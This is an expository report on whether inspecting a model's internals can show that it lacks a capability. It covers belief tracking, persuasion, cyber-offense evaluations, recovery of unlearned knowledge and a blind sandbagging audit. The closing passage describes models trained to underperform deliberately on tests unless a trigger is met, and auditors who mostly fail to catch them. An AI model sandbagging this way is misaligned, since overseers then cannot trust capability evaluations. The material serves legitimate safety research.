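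The most detailed account of how models track characters' beliefs comes from Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They wrote short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, then asked models what one of them believes a container holds. If Carla hasn't seen Bob fill the bottle, the right answer to a question about what she believes it holds is "unknown".

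In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the process has four main steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the network marks each character and object as the first or second in the story.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the position of the word "coffee" holds copies of the marks for Carla and the cup, together with a mark for "second drink".
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, the network copies their marks to the end of the prompt. Attention matches these with the marks stored at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink".
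4. Between layers 52 and 56, the network looks up which word was the second drink and retrieves "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. It resembles a pointer in a computer program, which stores the location of a piece of data instead of the data itself.

The researchers tested the account by swapping activations between two stories. In the other story, Carla and the cup came first, and the cup held tea. When they copied the activation at the end of that prompt into the original run after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it from any layer between 34 and 52, the answer became "beer". The account predicts this answer, which is wrong for both stories, because at that stage the activation means "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer.

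There is good but limited evidence that models have this mechanism. Each experiment used 80 stories with only two characters, and the model had answered questions about all of them correctly. When the story says that one character can watch the other, a further lookback retrieves information about what the watcher saw, but the researchers couldn't determine exactly what that information is. They also reported results for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, and found the mechanism operating on a separate set of stories.

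None of these four steps is specific to people, which is a problem for anyone trying to show that a model can't track beliefs. A network could use the same marks and lookups to track which variable in a program holds which value. An inspector who found them in a coding model would have no reason to call them a representation of human beliefs, and a developer who removed them would probably ruin the model's ability to code.

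Other studies suggest that some parts of a model are more specialised. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Zhu and colleagues on two models with seven billion parameters. They trained probes on attention heads to read characters' beliefs, then steered the activations along the directions the probes had found. This changed the models' performance on belief questions, including kinds not used to train the probes. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for discovering mechanisms, reports that some attention heads matter for questions about what somebody else believes. As training continued and the model got better at these questions, switching off those heads harmed its answers more.

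These studies show that such heads or directions exist in the models examined, not that every model that tracks beliefs has them. Failing to find them in another model therefore doesn't show that it can't track beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* also reports research which found that representations of other people's beliefs shift with irrelevant changes in wording, while representations of the facts stay fairly stable. A search that used one wording could therefore miss representations that another wording would reveal.

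### Persuading people without a model of them

A model with no way to track beliefs might still be able to change people's minds. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in a game where a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all the facts about the proposals, and the target knows only some. The persuader has to reveal two particular facts, because a target who learns nothing new won't switch, and one who learns everything will choose a different proposal from the one the persuader wants.

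In the first experiment, the target was a computer program that responded only to facts relevant to its assigned values. When the researchers showed o3 what the target knew and valued, it won 65% of games, compared with 22% for human persuaders. When the persuader had to find this out by asking, o3 won only 6%, no better than revealing facts at random, and people won 29%. In those games, people asked about the target's knowledge or values 6.1 times on average and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 times and revealed 5.3.

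The researchers then had people play the target instead of the program. In games where the persuader had to find out what the target knew and valued, o3 won 51% of 43 games and human persuaders won 34% of 44. With so few games, the difference could be due to chance, but o3 did far better than it would have by revealing facts at random. Moore and colleagues think o3 succeeded through rhetoric and because human targets are more cooperative than the program.

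The study didn't examine o3's internals, so it doesn't show that o3 lacks a model of its listeners. The researchers acknowledge that poor planning over several steps could also explain the 6%. o3 dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better when they have to ask. Still, the study casts doubt on the premise that any system able to steer people must have a component that works out what they think. If stock rhetoric is enough to persuade people, showing that a model lacks this component can't rule out that it can persuade them.

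### What a chess network learns about its players

A network can learn something about people from the records of chess games, which contain moves and no words. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small transformers only to predict the next character in the records of 16 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. The networks learned to play reasonable chess, and they also learned to represent how strong the players were, although the records didn't include the players' ratings.

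Karvonen trained a linear probe on activations from the middle of the game to distinguish players rated below 1,550 from players rated above 2,050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network, which has 50 million parameters. It was right 69.3% of the time on a network of the same design with random weights, presumably because even random weights pass on some information about the moves. Training the network therefore added about 21 percentage points to the probe's accuracy.

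He then tested whether the network used this information. He subtracted its average activations in weak players' games from its average activations in strong players' games, and added the difference, a "skill vector", to its activations as it played. He also tried a skill vector taken from the probe. In games that began with twenty random moves, the larger network beat the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess program, 16.7% of the time without a skill vector. Adding one raised this to 43.2%, and subtracting one lowered it to 5.9%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves make the game look like one between weak players, so the network predicts weak moves. From a normal starting position, adding a skill vector helped much less, raising the win rate from 69.6% to 72.3%.

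The network's training gave it a reason to estimate skill. Suppose that in a certain kind of position strong players choose a particular move 80% of the time and weak players 40%, and that half of all players are strong. A network that can't tell them apart can do no better than predict the move with 60% probability. If H(q) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability q, then knowing the player's strength saves

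H(0.6) − ½(H(0.8) + H(0.4)) ≈ 0.97 − 0.85 = 0.12 bits

on each such move. Over millions of games, training will favour a network that makes this saving.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program from 2018, learned by playing against itself, like the engine imagined earlier, so its training gave it no such incentive. This is a much better reason to expect that it doesn't represent human skill than failing to find such a representation in its activations would be.

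Probing a self-play network could also wrongly suggest that the network represents human behaviour. Such a network evaluates chess positions well, and a player whose moves repeatedly make the position worse is probably weak. A probe with access to those evaluations might learn to identify weak players by combining the network's knowledge of chess with the labels supplied by the probe's trainer. Its success wouldn't show that the network had learned anything about people.

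### What a probe that finds nothing is worth

Research on Othello, a board game with black and white discs, produced a well-known false negative. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a network on records of the game and searched its activations for a representation of the board. Linear probes failed to find one, though more complex probes succeeded. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes also succeeded if the discs were labelled "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white".

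A little algebra shows why the labels made such a difference. For a disc on a given square, let m be 1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. If c is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

c = m × t

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of m and t, and no such sum has the right sign in all four cases. The single artificial neuron discussed earlier failed for the same reason. The network had information about colour, but in a form that a linear probe for colour couldn't read.

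The same thing could happen with beliefs. Suppose a model records whether a claim is true and whether the user agrees with the model about it, each as 1 for yes and −1 for no. The product of the two is 1 if the user believes the claim and −1 if not. A linear probe for "the user believes this" would fail, even though the model contained the information needed to work out the answer.

A more powerful probe creates a different problem. If the conversation reveals the user's age and the activations preserve most of the text, a powerful enough probe can compute the age from them even if the network never did. Researchers who want to show that a model represents something should therefore use a simple probe and compare it with a baseline such as word counts. To show that the information is absent, they need the most powerful probe they can train, but that probe will almost always find some information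 about a trait that the text reveals.

Results also depend on the data. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, probes for users' education on Gemma failed to beat the baselines in one dataset but beat them in the other. Someone with only the first dataset might have concluded that Gemma had no information about education. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes taking a network apart to learn what its components do from choosing a concept and looking for components that match it. Probing takes the second approach, so a failed probe is evidence only that the model doesn't represent the concept as the researcher defined it, in the layers and texts examined.

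### Models that could pass

The argument from a missing part is most promising for models whose training contains almost no information about people. Examples include game engines that learn by self-play and theorem provers that learn from randomly generated statements and an automatic checker. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. In these cases, the evidence comes mainly from how the developers trained the model, and searching its internals is a way to check that it hasn't picked up information about people anyway.

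STEM AI would be a harder case if its developers trained it on research papers, because authors write papers to convince readers and disagree with one another in them. Removing the prose and keeping only the proofs would help, but people choose the steps of a proof as they do chess moves, so a network might still learn to estimate the author's expertise. That wouldn't enable it to hold a conversation, let alone manipulate anyone. A developer could reasonably claim that such a model can't persuade people, while admitting that it estimates some of their traits, provided that the claim allows for only a small amount of further training.

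For a general language model, which has learned from text that people wrote, the starting assumption should be that it can model them. Suppose an inspector is 99% sure of this before looking, and that her search would miss the capability one time in ten. If she finds nothing, the probability is still

(0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

For a self-play engine, she might start at 1%, and the same unsuccessful search would bring the probability down to 0.1%.

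## Can a model find security vulnerabilities?

The most capable models of 2026 can find security vulnerabilities, so no explanation of their internals could show that they lack the capability. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on exercises where it had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives a success rate of 73% on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

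In September, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the flaws in a public benchmark during training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

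AISI's networks were easier targets than many real ones, because they had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

One of AISI's results shows how little a failure can prove. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment. AISI noted that the model got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the network, so the result didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. The newer version has different weights, so the older one may have been unable to complete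 Cooling Tower. But even ten failures in a row would have shown only that the older version's success rate was below about 26%.

### Which models might lack it

Only models that are smaller, more specialised or more restricted than these could be unable to find vulnerabilities. The imagined protein-folding network and chess engine are easy cases, because neither can read a program. Among language models, the most likely to lack the ability are those with only a few billion parameters and those trained on little or no code.

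Claims about today's small models may not hold for the next ones. According to AISI, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

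As with a filter, restricting who can use a model or training it to refuse doesn't remove the capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed, but at first only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and it refused 91.5% of them in tests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who kept all code out of a model's training would have a much better reason to think it lacked the capability.

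### What the skill consists of

Suppose an online shop's program charges customers the price of an item multiplied by the quantity ordered. The programmer assumed the quantity would always be positive, but the program doesn't check this, so an order for −3 items would produce a refund.

To find this flaw, a model has to read the code and follow the quantity from the order form to the calculation. It then has to identify an assumption that the calculation depends on but the program doesn't enforce. In a large program, it also has to plan which files to read, keep track of what it has ruled out, and run tests to check suspected flaws.

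Ordinary programming needs all of these abilities. To find out why a total is wrong, a programmer also follows a number through the program, and most debugging consists of finding false assumptions. If a customer typed −3 by mistake, the shop's flaw would be an ordinary bug. It becomes a vulnerability because someone can profit from triggering it on purpose, which depends on facts outside the code, such as whether strangers can place orders. Adding a feature to a large program also requires planning over many steps.

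The argument from a missing part is therefore hard to apply to a model that programs well, because there are few parts it could be missing. The most distinctive part of the skill is probably knowledge of past attacks and the kinds of mistakes that made them possible. A developer could try to keep this knowledge out of training, but a user could easily put much of it in a prompt. A model can also find some flaws by combining skills unrelated to security, as the example of the two message lengths showed.

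A defender of the argument could limit the claim to the hardest flaws, such as those in well-protected browsers and operating systems. That narrower claim is more plausible, because many competent programmers can't find such flaws. But expert programmers may differ from ordinary ones mainly in how much they know and how reliably they do the same things. If the same is true of models, an expert model would have no component that an ordinary one lacks.

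A model might lack one of the ordinary programming abilities needed to find vulnerabilities. For example, a model that loses track of a value after fifty lines of code will miss any flaw that depends on following it further. Showing that a model has this weakness could support a claim that it can't find such flaws, but the same weakness would make it a poor coding assistant. A developer is therefore unlikely to be able to offer a coding assistant that programs well but can't find flaws.

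### Flaws or surface cues

Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet found features for unsafe code, though its researchers cautioned against concluding much from them. Several later studies of how models judge whether code is vulnerable suggest that the models often rely on cues that accompany flaws rather than on the flaws themselves.

Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, fine-tuned five code models on PrimeVul, a collection of about 225,000 functions (short units of a program) from open-source projects. About 6,000 of the functions contain vulnerabilities. They compared the models with a simple classifier given only 23 measurements of each function, such as its number of loops. On the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the flaws and raises few false alarms, the best code model scored 20.7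 out of 100, the simple classifier 20.3 and random guessing 4.4. A classifier given only the number of local variables did more than 90% as well as the one given all 23 measurements.

Weissberg and colleagues tested whether the models depended on such measurements by comparing earlier and later versions of the same functions from the projects' histories. Changes in the measurements accounted for 25% to 42% of the variation in how three small models' predictions changed, but almost none of it for two models with seven billion parameters. The larger models detected flaws no better than the small ones, so the researchers suspect that they use other simple cues. The test can't fully separate the effect of a function's size from that of its meaning, since a real edit usually changes both.

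These findings show how the models did one task after training on one collection of code. If larger functions in PrimeVul are more often vulnerable, fine-tuning may have taught the models to rely on size even if they could have learned a better method. Using these findings to show that a model can't find vulnerabilities would be another case of the argument from the task.

Other research also suggests that models rely on surface cues. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models do worse when researchers rename variables, reorder code or reformat it without changing what it does. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) attributes false alarms in unfamiliar programming languages to memorised surface cues. In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities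 with Large Language Models* (2025), most of the models tested did worse after renaming, although the reasoning models GPT-5 and o3 reached F1 scores above 0.83 (out of 1) on the study's main benchmark.

A stricter test gives a model two versions of the same function, one with a flaw and one after the repair. To succeed, the model has to flag the first and clear the second. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave this test to 68 models. Suppose a model ignores the code and flags every function with probability p. It gets a pair right with probability

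p(1 − p)

A model that guesses independently, calling each version vulnerable with probability p, is as likely to get both versions in a pair wrong as to get both right, so the difference between those two rates is zero whatever p is. For 37 of the 68 models, the measured difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Most models gave both versions the same answer more often than independent guessing would, so their answers seem to depend largely on the code the two versions share.

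Even strong models did badly. Claude Opus 4.8 got 17.7% of pairs right and 1.9% backwards, and flagged both versions in 53% of pairs. Yet its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had completed an average of half the steps in AISI's simulated attack. One likely reason for the low score is that many functions are vulnerable only because of how the rest of the program uses them, and the model saw each function alone and couldn't run it. Cichoń and Dmitruk point out that nobody had measured how well people do on these pairs, so a low score on this test is weak evidence that a model can't find flaws in a whole program.

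A required answer format can also hide an ability. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025), a code model with 14 billion parameters correctly judged 25% of the vulnerable samples and 55% of the secure ones when asked directly. But 27% of its answers in each group were missing or in the wrong format. For one type of flaw, 91% of its answers on secure code were unusable.

### What probes find

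Some models' activations contain information about security flaws that is missing from their answers. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) trained linear probes on five open models using Python functions with four types of flaw, then tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types. The probes scored the flawed function above its repaired version in 61% to 67% of cases. The models' written verdicts were the same for both versions in 72% to 97% of cases.

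The comparison is closer if the tester doesn't force the model to choose a word. Wiryadi also compared the probabilities the models gave to "yes" and "no" after they had written out their reasoning. The probes still did better on every model, but the difference was statistically significant for only one. So the probabilities contained some of the information that seemed to be missing from the output.

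*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) examined eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, using C programs. Linear probes could usually distinguish one type of vulnerability from another, with a median score of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing. They were much worse at distinguishing vulnerable code from secure code, with a best score of 0.65. But when the researchers compared vulnerable and secure versions of the same function, the vulnerable version lay further along a particular direction in the activations in 87% to 88% of pairs.

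Both results can be true at once. Suppose a flaw always adds 5 points to a function's score along that direction, while the scores of unrelated functions have a standard deviation of 10 points. Every flawed function then scores above its own repaired version. But if the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen flawed function scores above a randomly chosen sound one only about 64% of the time. An inspector who probed for "vulnerable" as a yes-or-no label might conclude that the model hardly represented flaws, much as the first Othello probes failed to find the board. Melo and colleagues also tried a small nonlinear probe, which did no better.

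It's also unclear whether these probes detect flaws. A direction that Melo and colleagues found with one type of flaw also ranked most pairs correctly for other types. This might mean that the models represent vulnerability in general, but it might equally mean that the direction tracks whether somebody has patched the code. Melo and colleagues say they would need pairs from other kinds of edit to test the second explanation.

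Cichoń and Dmitruk's results favour the less impressive explanation, that their probes respond to code that repairs typically add, such as an extra check. The repaired version was longer in 87.5% of their pairs. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the probes still ranked 78% correctly, compared with 64% for a method based on word counts. But when the repair had removed code, the probes' median accuracy fell to 55%, close to guessing. The researchers didn't test whether changing the activations along the probes' direction changed the model's answer, so they don't know whether the model uses this information.

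### A circuit for judging code

*Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) traced how Gemma-2-2b, a model with two billion parameters, classified 472 functions from PrimeVul, half of them vulnerable. The five attention heads that differed most between vulnerable and safe functions all focused more sharply on the safe ones. The researchers concluded that these heads recognise safe patterns, such as a length check, and that the model calls code vulnerable when they find none.

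If this is right, the heads would look harmless to an inspector, because any coding assistant should recognise careful programming.

Al Atiiq and colleagues then disabled parts of the network. They tested it only on functions that the model had already judged correctly, so it initially caught 100% of the vulnerable ones. This share fell to 6% when they replaced the activations in layer 11 with their average, and to 51% when they switched off twenty neurons in layer 7 that were more active on vulnerable code. Their percentages are consistent with a set of 83 vulnerable functions and 222 safe ones. If those were all of the model's correct answers, it had originally caught only 35% of the 236 vulnerable functions.

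One ablation result does not fit the proposed explanation well. If the model classifies code as vulnerable when its safe-pattern heads detect nothing, then disabling one of these heads should make it classify more code as vulnerable. When the researchers disabled one in the first layer, the model instead missed more than a third of the vulnerable functions it had previously identified, while still classifying 95% of the safe ones correctly. The head may also do something else, or its description may be wrong.

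Function size could more simply explain how sharply the heads focused. Attention tends to spread more thinly over longer text, and work by Weissberg and colleagues suggests that vulnerable functions in this collection are often larger. Al Atiiq and colleagues don't report controlling for length. Their study shows that some layers and neurons matter to the model's classifications, but not that the model detects flaws by the absence of safe patterns.

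### From one token to a long run

All these studies examine a verdict on a short piece of code, but the capability that concerns AISI and OpenAI appears over long runs with tools. Models with similar skills on short tasks can perform very differently on long ones. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that Mythos Preview did about as well as other leading models on many of AISI's isolated tasks but stood out over extended sequences of actions.

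A small difference in how reliably a model performs each step can make a large difference in how often it completes a long attack. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, the model gets each one right with probability q, and a single mistake ends the run. The chance of finishing is then q³². The model finishes about 30% of its runs if q is 96.3% and about 60% if q is 98.4%, which are the rates at which the two versions of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. Under these assumptions, an explanation would have to predict the success rate of a single step to within about two percentage points to tell the versions apart.

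Failing at single steps doesn't show that a model can't complete a long attack, because a model with tools can often see that a step has failed and try again. By the calculation above, a model that gets 87% of steps right would finish only about 1% of its runs without retries. If it can try each step up to seven times, it needs to succeed on only half of its tries to finish 78% of its runs. A long attack may therefore depend less on any skill specific to security than on noticing and correcting mistakes, which every good coding agent has to do.

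Most methods for tracing circuits explain why a model produced a single token. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each run on its simulated networks, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Even if only one token in a thousand reflected an important decision, explaining a run of that length would take 100,000 attribution graphs.

*From Observation to Explanation* (Rahman, 2026) proposes tracing circuits token by token to find out why model-written code has the weaknesses it does. The thesis also reports that models correctly solve 84% to 89% of artificial programming tasks but only 24% to 35% of tasks involving larger units of real-world code. An explanation based on small tasks may therefore describe conditions that are unusual in practice.

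People can read much of a long run without looking inside the network, because the model writes out its commands and often its reasoning. This can help them find where a run went wrong. But the 2025 literature review reports that models often give invented or misleading reasons for their verdicts on code. A transcript also covers only a past run, so it doesn't show what the model would do with a different program or a larger budget.

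Researchers might avoid explaining the whole run if they could find a bottleneck, a step that every successful run must include. For example, to find any flaw, the network might have to identify an assumption in the program that can fail. If an explanation showed that the network couldn't do this with any prompt or training within the elicitation budget, giving it more steps wouldn't help.

However, a model can often get around such a step. It can write down what the program assumes and what it actually receives, then compare the two later, so that no single step requires it to recognise the flaw. It can also use a fuzzing tool to find the flaw. A useful bottleneck would have to be a step that neither notes nor tools could replace, and none of these studies identifies one.

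## Tests on models whose capabilities are known

When a probe or a search for features finds no sign of a capability, researchers usually can't check the result, because they don't know what the model can do. But they can test the method on models whose capabilities they fixed in advance. In some of these models a capability is dormant: it doesn't show in ordinary answers but returns with a little elicitation. In others it is absent, because the model never learned it. A method for showing absence has to distinguish the two. Reporting a dormant capability as absent is a miss, and reporting an absent one as present is a false alarm.

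### Facts that return after retraining

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model and keep the rest. It produces convenient test models because researchers know what knowledge the model had beforehand. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proposed eight additional checks on such models, including questions in other languages, brief retraining, and a search of the activations for the lost knowledge. In one model that had supposedly lost its knowledge of Harry Potter, changing the format of the questions brought some of it back.

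Retraining is a strong test, but it may teach the model the facts again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger avoided this by splitting the unlearned facts into two groups that share almost no information. They retrained the model on the first group and tested it on the second. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if the model recovers the second group, those facts must have still been in its weights after unlearning.

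They tried three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The facts to be unlearned included dates of twentieth-century events and answers from WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. After retraining on 628 questions, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This held for all three methods when the facts came from the model's original training and the unlearning had done little damage to its other knowledge.

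Most of the knowledge had survived, but the 88% slightly overstates how much the retraining recovered, because guessing already scores 25% on four-option questions. If the original model scored 65%, the unlearned one would score about 57% after retraining, which is 80% of the way from guessing to the original score.

Deeb and Roger also ran controls for both kinds of error. To check for false alarms, they invented names and birthdays, then took a model that had never seen them and retrained it on some. Its best accuracy on the rest was 31.2%, not far above guessing. To check for misses, they built a model that had to retain the facts. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to only the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

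Deeb and Roger's test needs facts that are independent of one another. This limit matters for both of the capabilities in question, because a skill doesn't divide into independent parts. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, where practising one part helps with the rest. They also warn that retraining could miss facts that a model hides separately, each in a different part of the network.

The choice of retraining data matters too. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that retraining on harmless text undid two unlearning methods. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), some families of methods hold up better against retraining on the unlearned subject, and others against retraining on unrelated data. A tester who uses only one kind of data could easily mistake a suppressed capability for a removed one.

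Performance lost through unlearning can sometimes be recovered without retraining. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which changing a model's activations, but not its weights, restored its score on biology questions to the level before unlearning. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a similar intervention recovered more than half of the lost performance on English questions.

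### What inspection finds in an unlearned model

Internal inspection has a mixed record on these models. Deeb and Roger tested several unlearning methods, including RMU, which disrupts a model's activations whenever the forbidden subject comes up. They note that linear probes do poorly on RMU models, although prompting can still extract the knowledge. Someone who relied on the probes would have wrongly reported that the knowledge was gone.

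Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, replaced the linear probe with a decoder that writes out whole answers. They trained one decoder for each layer on some of the forgotten questions, then tested it on others. One question was about the year a television presenter had hosted a party. Models unlearned in three different ways answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005, for all three. The decoders also recovered much that linear probes had missed in RMU models.

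They also proved that knowledge can vanish from a model's outputs and remain in its activations. The reason is that the probability of each word depends only on the differences between the words' scores. Suppose that only two answers are possible, and that a model gives "2005" a score of 3 and "2004" a score of 1. Adding 7 to both scores changes nothing:

e³ / (e³ + e¹) = e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁸) ≈ 88%

If changing the activations along some direction adds the same amount to every token's score, the model can store information along that direction without affecting what it writes. A decoder trained on the activations can still read the information, and fine-tuning might make the model use it again.

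A trained decoder can also raise false alarms, because it may answer the test questions partly from what it learned in its own training. The best check is to train the same kind of decoder on a model that never learned the facts. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) made a similar comparison for networks that sort pictures into ten categories. After the most thorough unlearning method it tested, a linear probe still recognised 46% of the pictures in the forgotten category, compared with about 10% for guessing. The result was similar for a network retrained without that category. A network that has never learned about horses may still have learned about legs and fur, and a probe can use those features to recognise horses.

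*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses a better design, with artificial sequences generated by known rules. Fine-tuning removes some of the rules from the network's behaviour. The researchers then train a probe on sequences that use only the remaining rules and test it on sequences that use a deleted one, so the probe can't learn the deleted rule from its own training. They conclude that behaviour disappears quickly while representations change slowly.

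In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) test whether a model knows a subject without training a probe. They ask the model many questions about the subject, then ask them again with the names removed. For each question, they subtract the activations for the anonymous version from those for the original. These differences should mostly point the same way if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't. They compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about authors invented by other researchers. The differences for the invented authors scattered more in all ten models tested, by an average of 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 2.

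The separation is impressive, but the test was easy. Peleg and colleagues chose the layer that separated the two subjects best, although they report that a fixed layer worked about as well. Also, the Harry Potter questions are all about one fictional world, while the others may be about several unrelated people, which could scatter the differences regardless of what the model knows.

The method worked less well on unlearned models. Across about 45 combinations of model, subject and unlearning method, the correlation between scatter and how much knowledge returned when the prompt included examples was about −0.5, which accounts for only a quarter of the variation. For some other ways of recovering the knowledge, the correlation was positive. The method can distinguish a famous subject from an invented one, but it can't yet reliably show whether knowledge that no longer appears in a model's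 answers is gone.

### Models that never saw the material

Peleg and colleagues say that the ideal comparison would be a model trained from scratch on text that excludes the subject, but that this is too expensive for most researchers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did roughly this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), training several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on all the text, and others after removing documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed any document with at least two terms from a long list, about 8% of the main training text.

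The usual multiple-choice benchmark could hardly distinguish knowledge from good guessing in these models. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50%. They therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

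They then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models whose knowledge had only been suppressed after training, which usually regain it within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles also quickly undid the suppression, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. Retraining therefore revealed a large difference between absent and dormant knowledge that ordinary answers mostly did not show.

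The 305 million tokens are less than a thousandth of what the models read in their original training, and a run took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much. Anyone who can run a hundred training steps can probably run more than 10,000. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, and mention that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They have shown that a small elicitation budget doesn't recover the knowledge, but not whether a larger one would.

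The filtered models lacked facts, but they answered questions about a paper well when O'Brien and colleagues put its abstract in the prompt. Models with suppressed knowledge did worse on this test, because the suppression also interferes with reading about the subject. Correctly finding no trace of the facts in a filtered model's weights therefore wouldn't show that the model can't use them when they are in its prompt.

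Filtering training data doesn't guarantee that a model lacks the removed knowledge either. *Under the Influence* (2026) compared small models trained on a full collection of text with models trained without the passages that supported certain facts. Accuracy on those facts fell by only 3.7 percentage points in one collection and 3.2 in the other. The full model was right and the filtered model wrong on only 261 of the 3,221 facts supported by Wikipedia. The filter may have missed other passages with the same facts, or the full model may have learned few of those facts to begin with. Either way, researchers have to check that a filtered model performs differently from one trained on the full collection before using it as an example of absence.

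*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by other researchers, continues this work by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, which could spare much of the harmless text around them. O'Brien and colleagues say that several leading AI companies have mentioned filtering their training text, but that none has explained exactly what it removed or how it checked the result.

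Their list of open problems includes the question "What does ignorance look like, mechanistically?" They say little research has examined it, and they released their models partly so that others could. Until someone answers it, an inspector has no description of ignorance to compare a new model with.

### A blind audit

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models had the knowledge. Inspectors of a real model wouldn't, so a fairer test keeps the answer from the inspectors. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran such a test at AISI with researchers from Anthropic and FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. One team prepared five models, training two to underperform on some tests unless a set condition was met. The other three were benign, though some had odd habits. A second team had to work out which models were hiding their ability, and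 on which tests.

The auditors first spent 160 hours without permission to train the models, and classified one of the five correctly. They suspected all three benign models, and said they were confident that only one model was fit for release, but that model was hiding skills across many tests. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, they classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

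| Method | Model hiding many skills | Model hiding one skill | Benign models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed | Some suspicion | Frequent false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Missed | Caught after an 8-point rise | Rises of similar size |
| Probes for deception | Flagged on many tests | Missed | False alarms from harmless habits |
| Fine-tuning on one correct example | Caught | 35-point rise, but only in a later check | Some rises, including 10 points on science questions |

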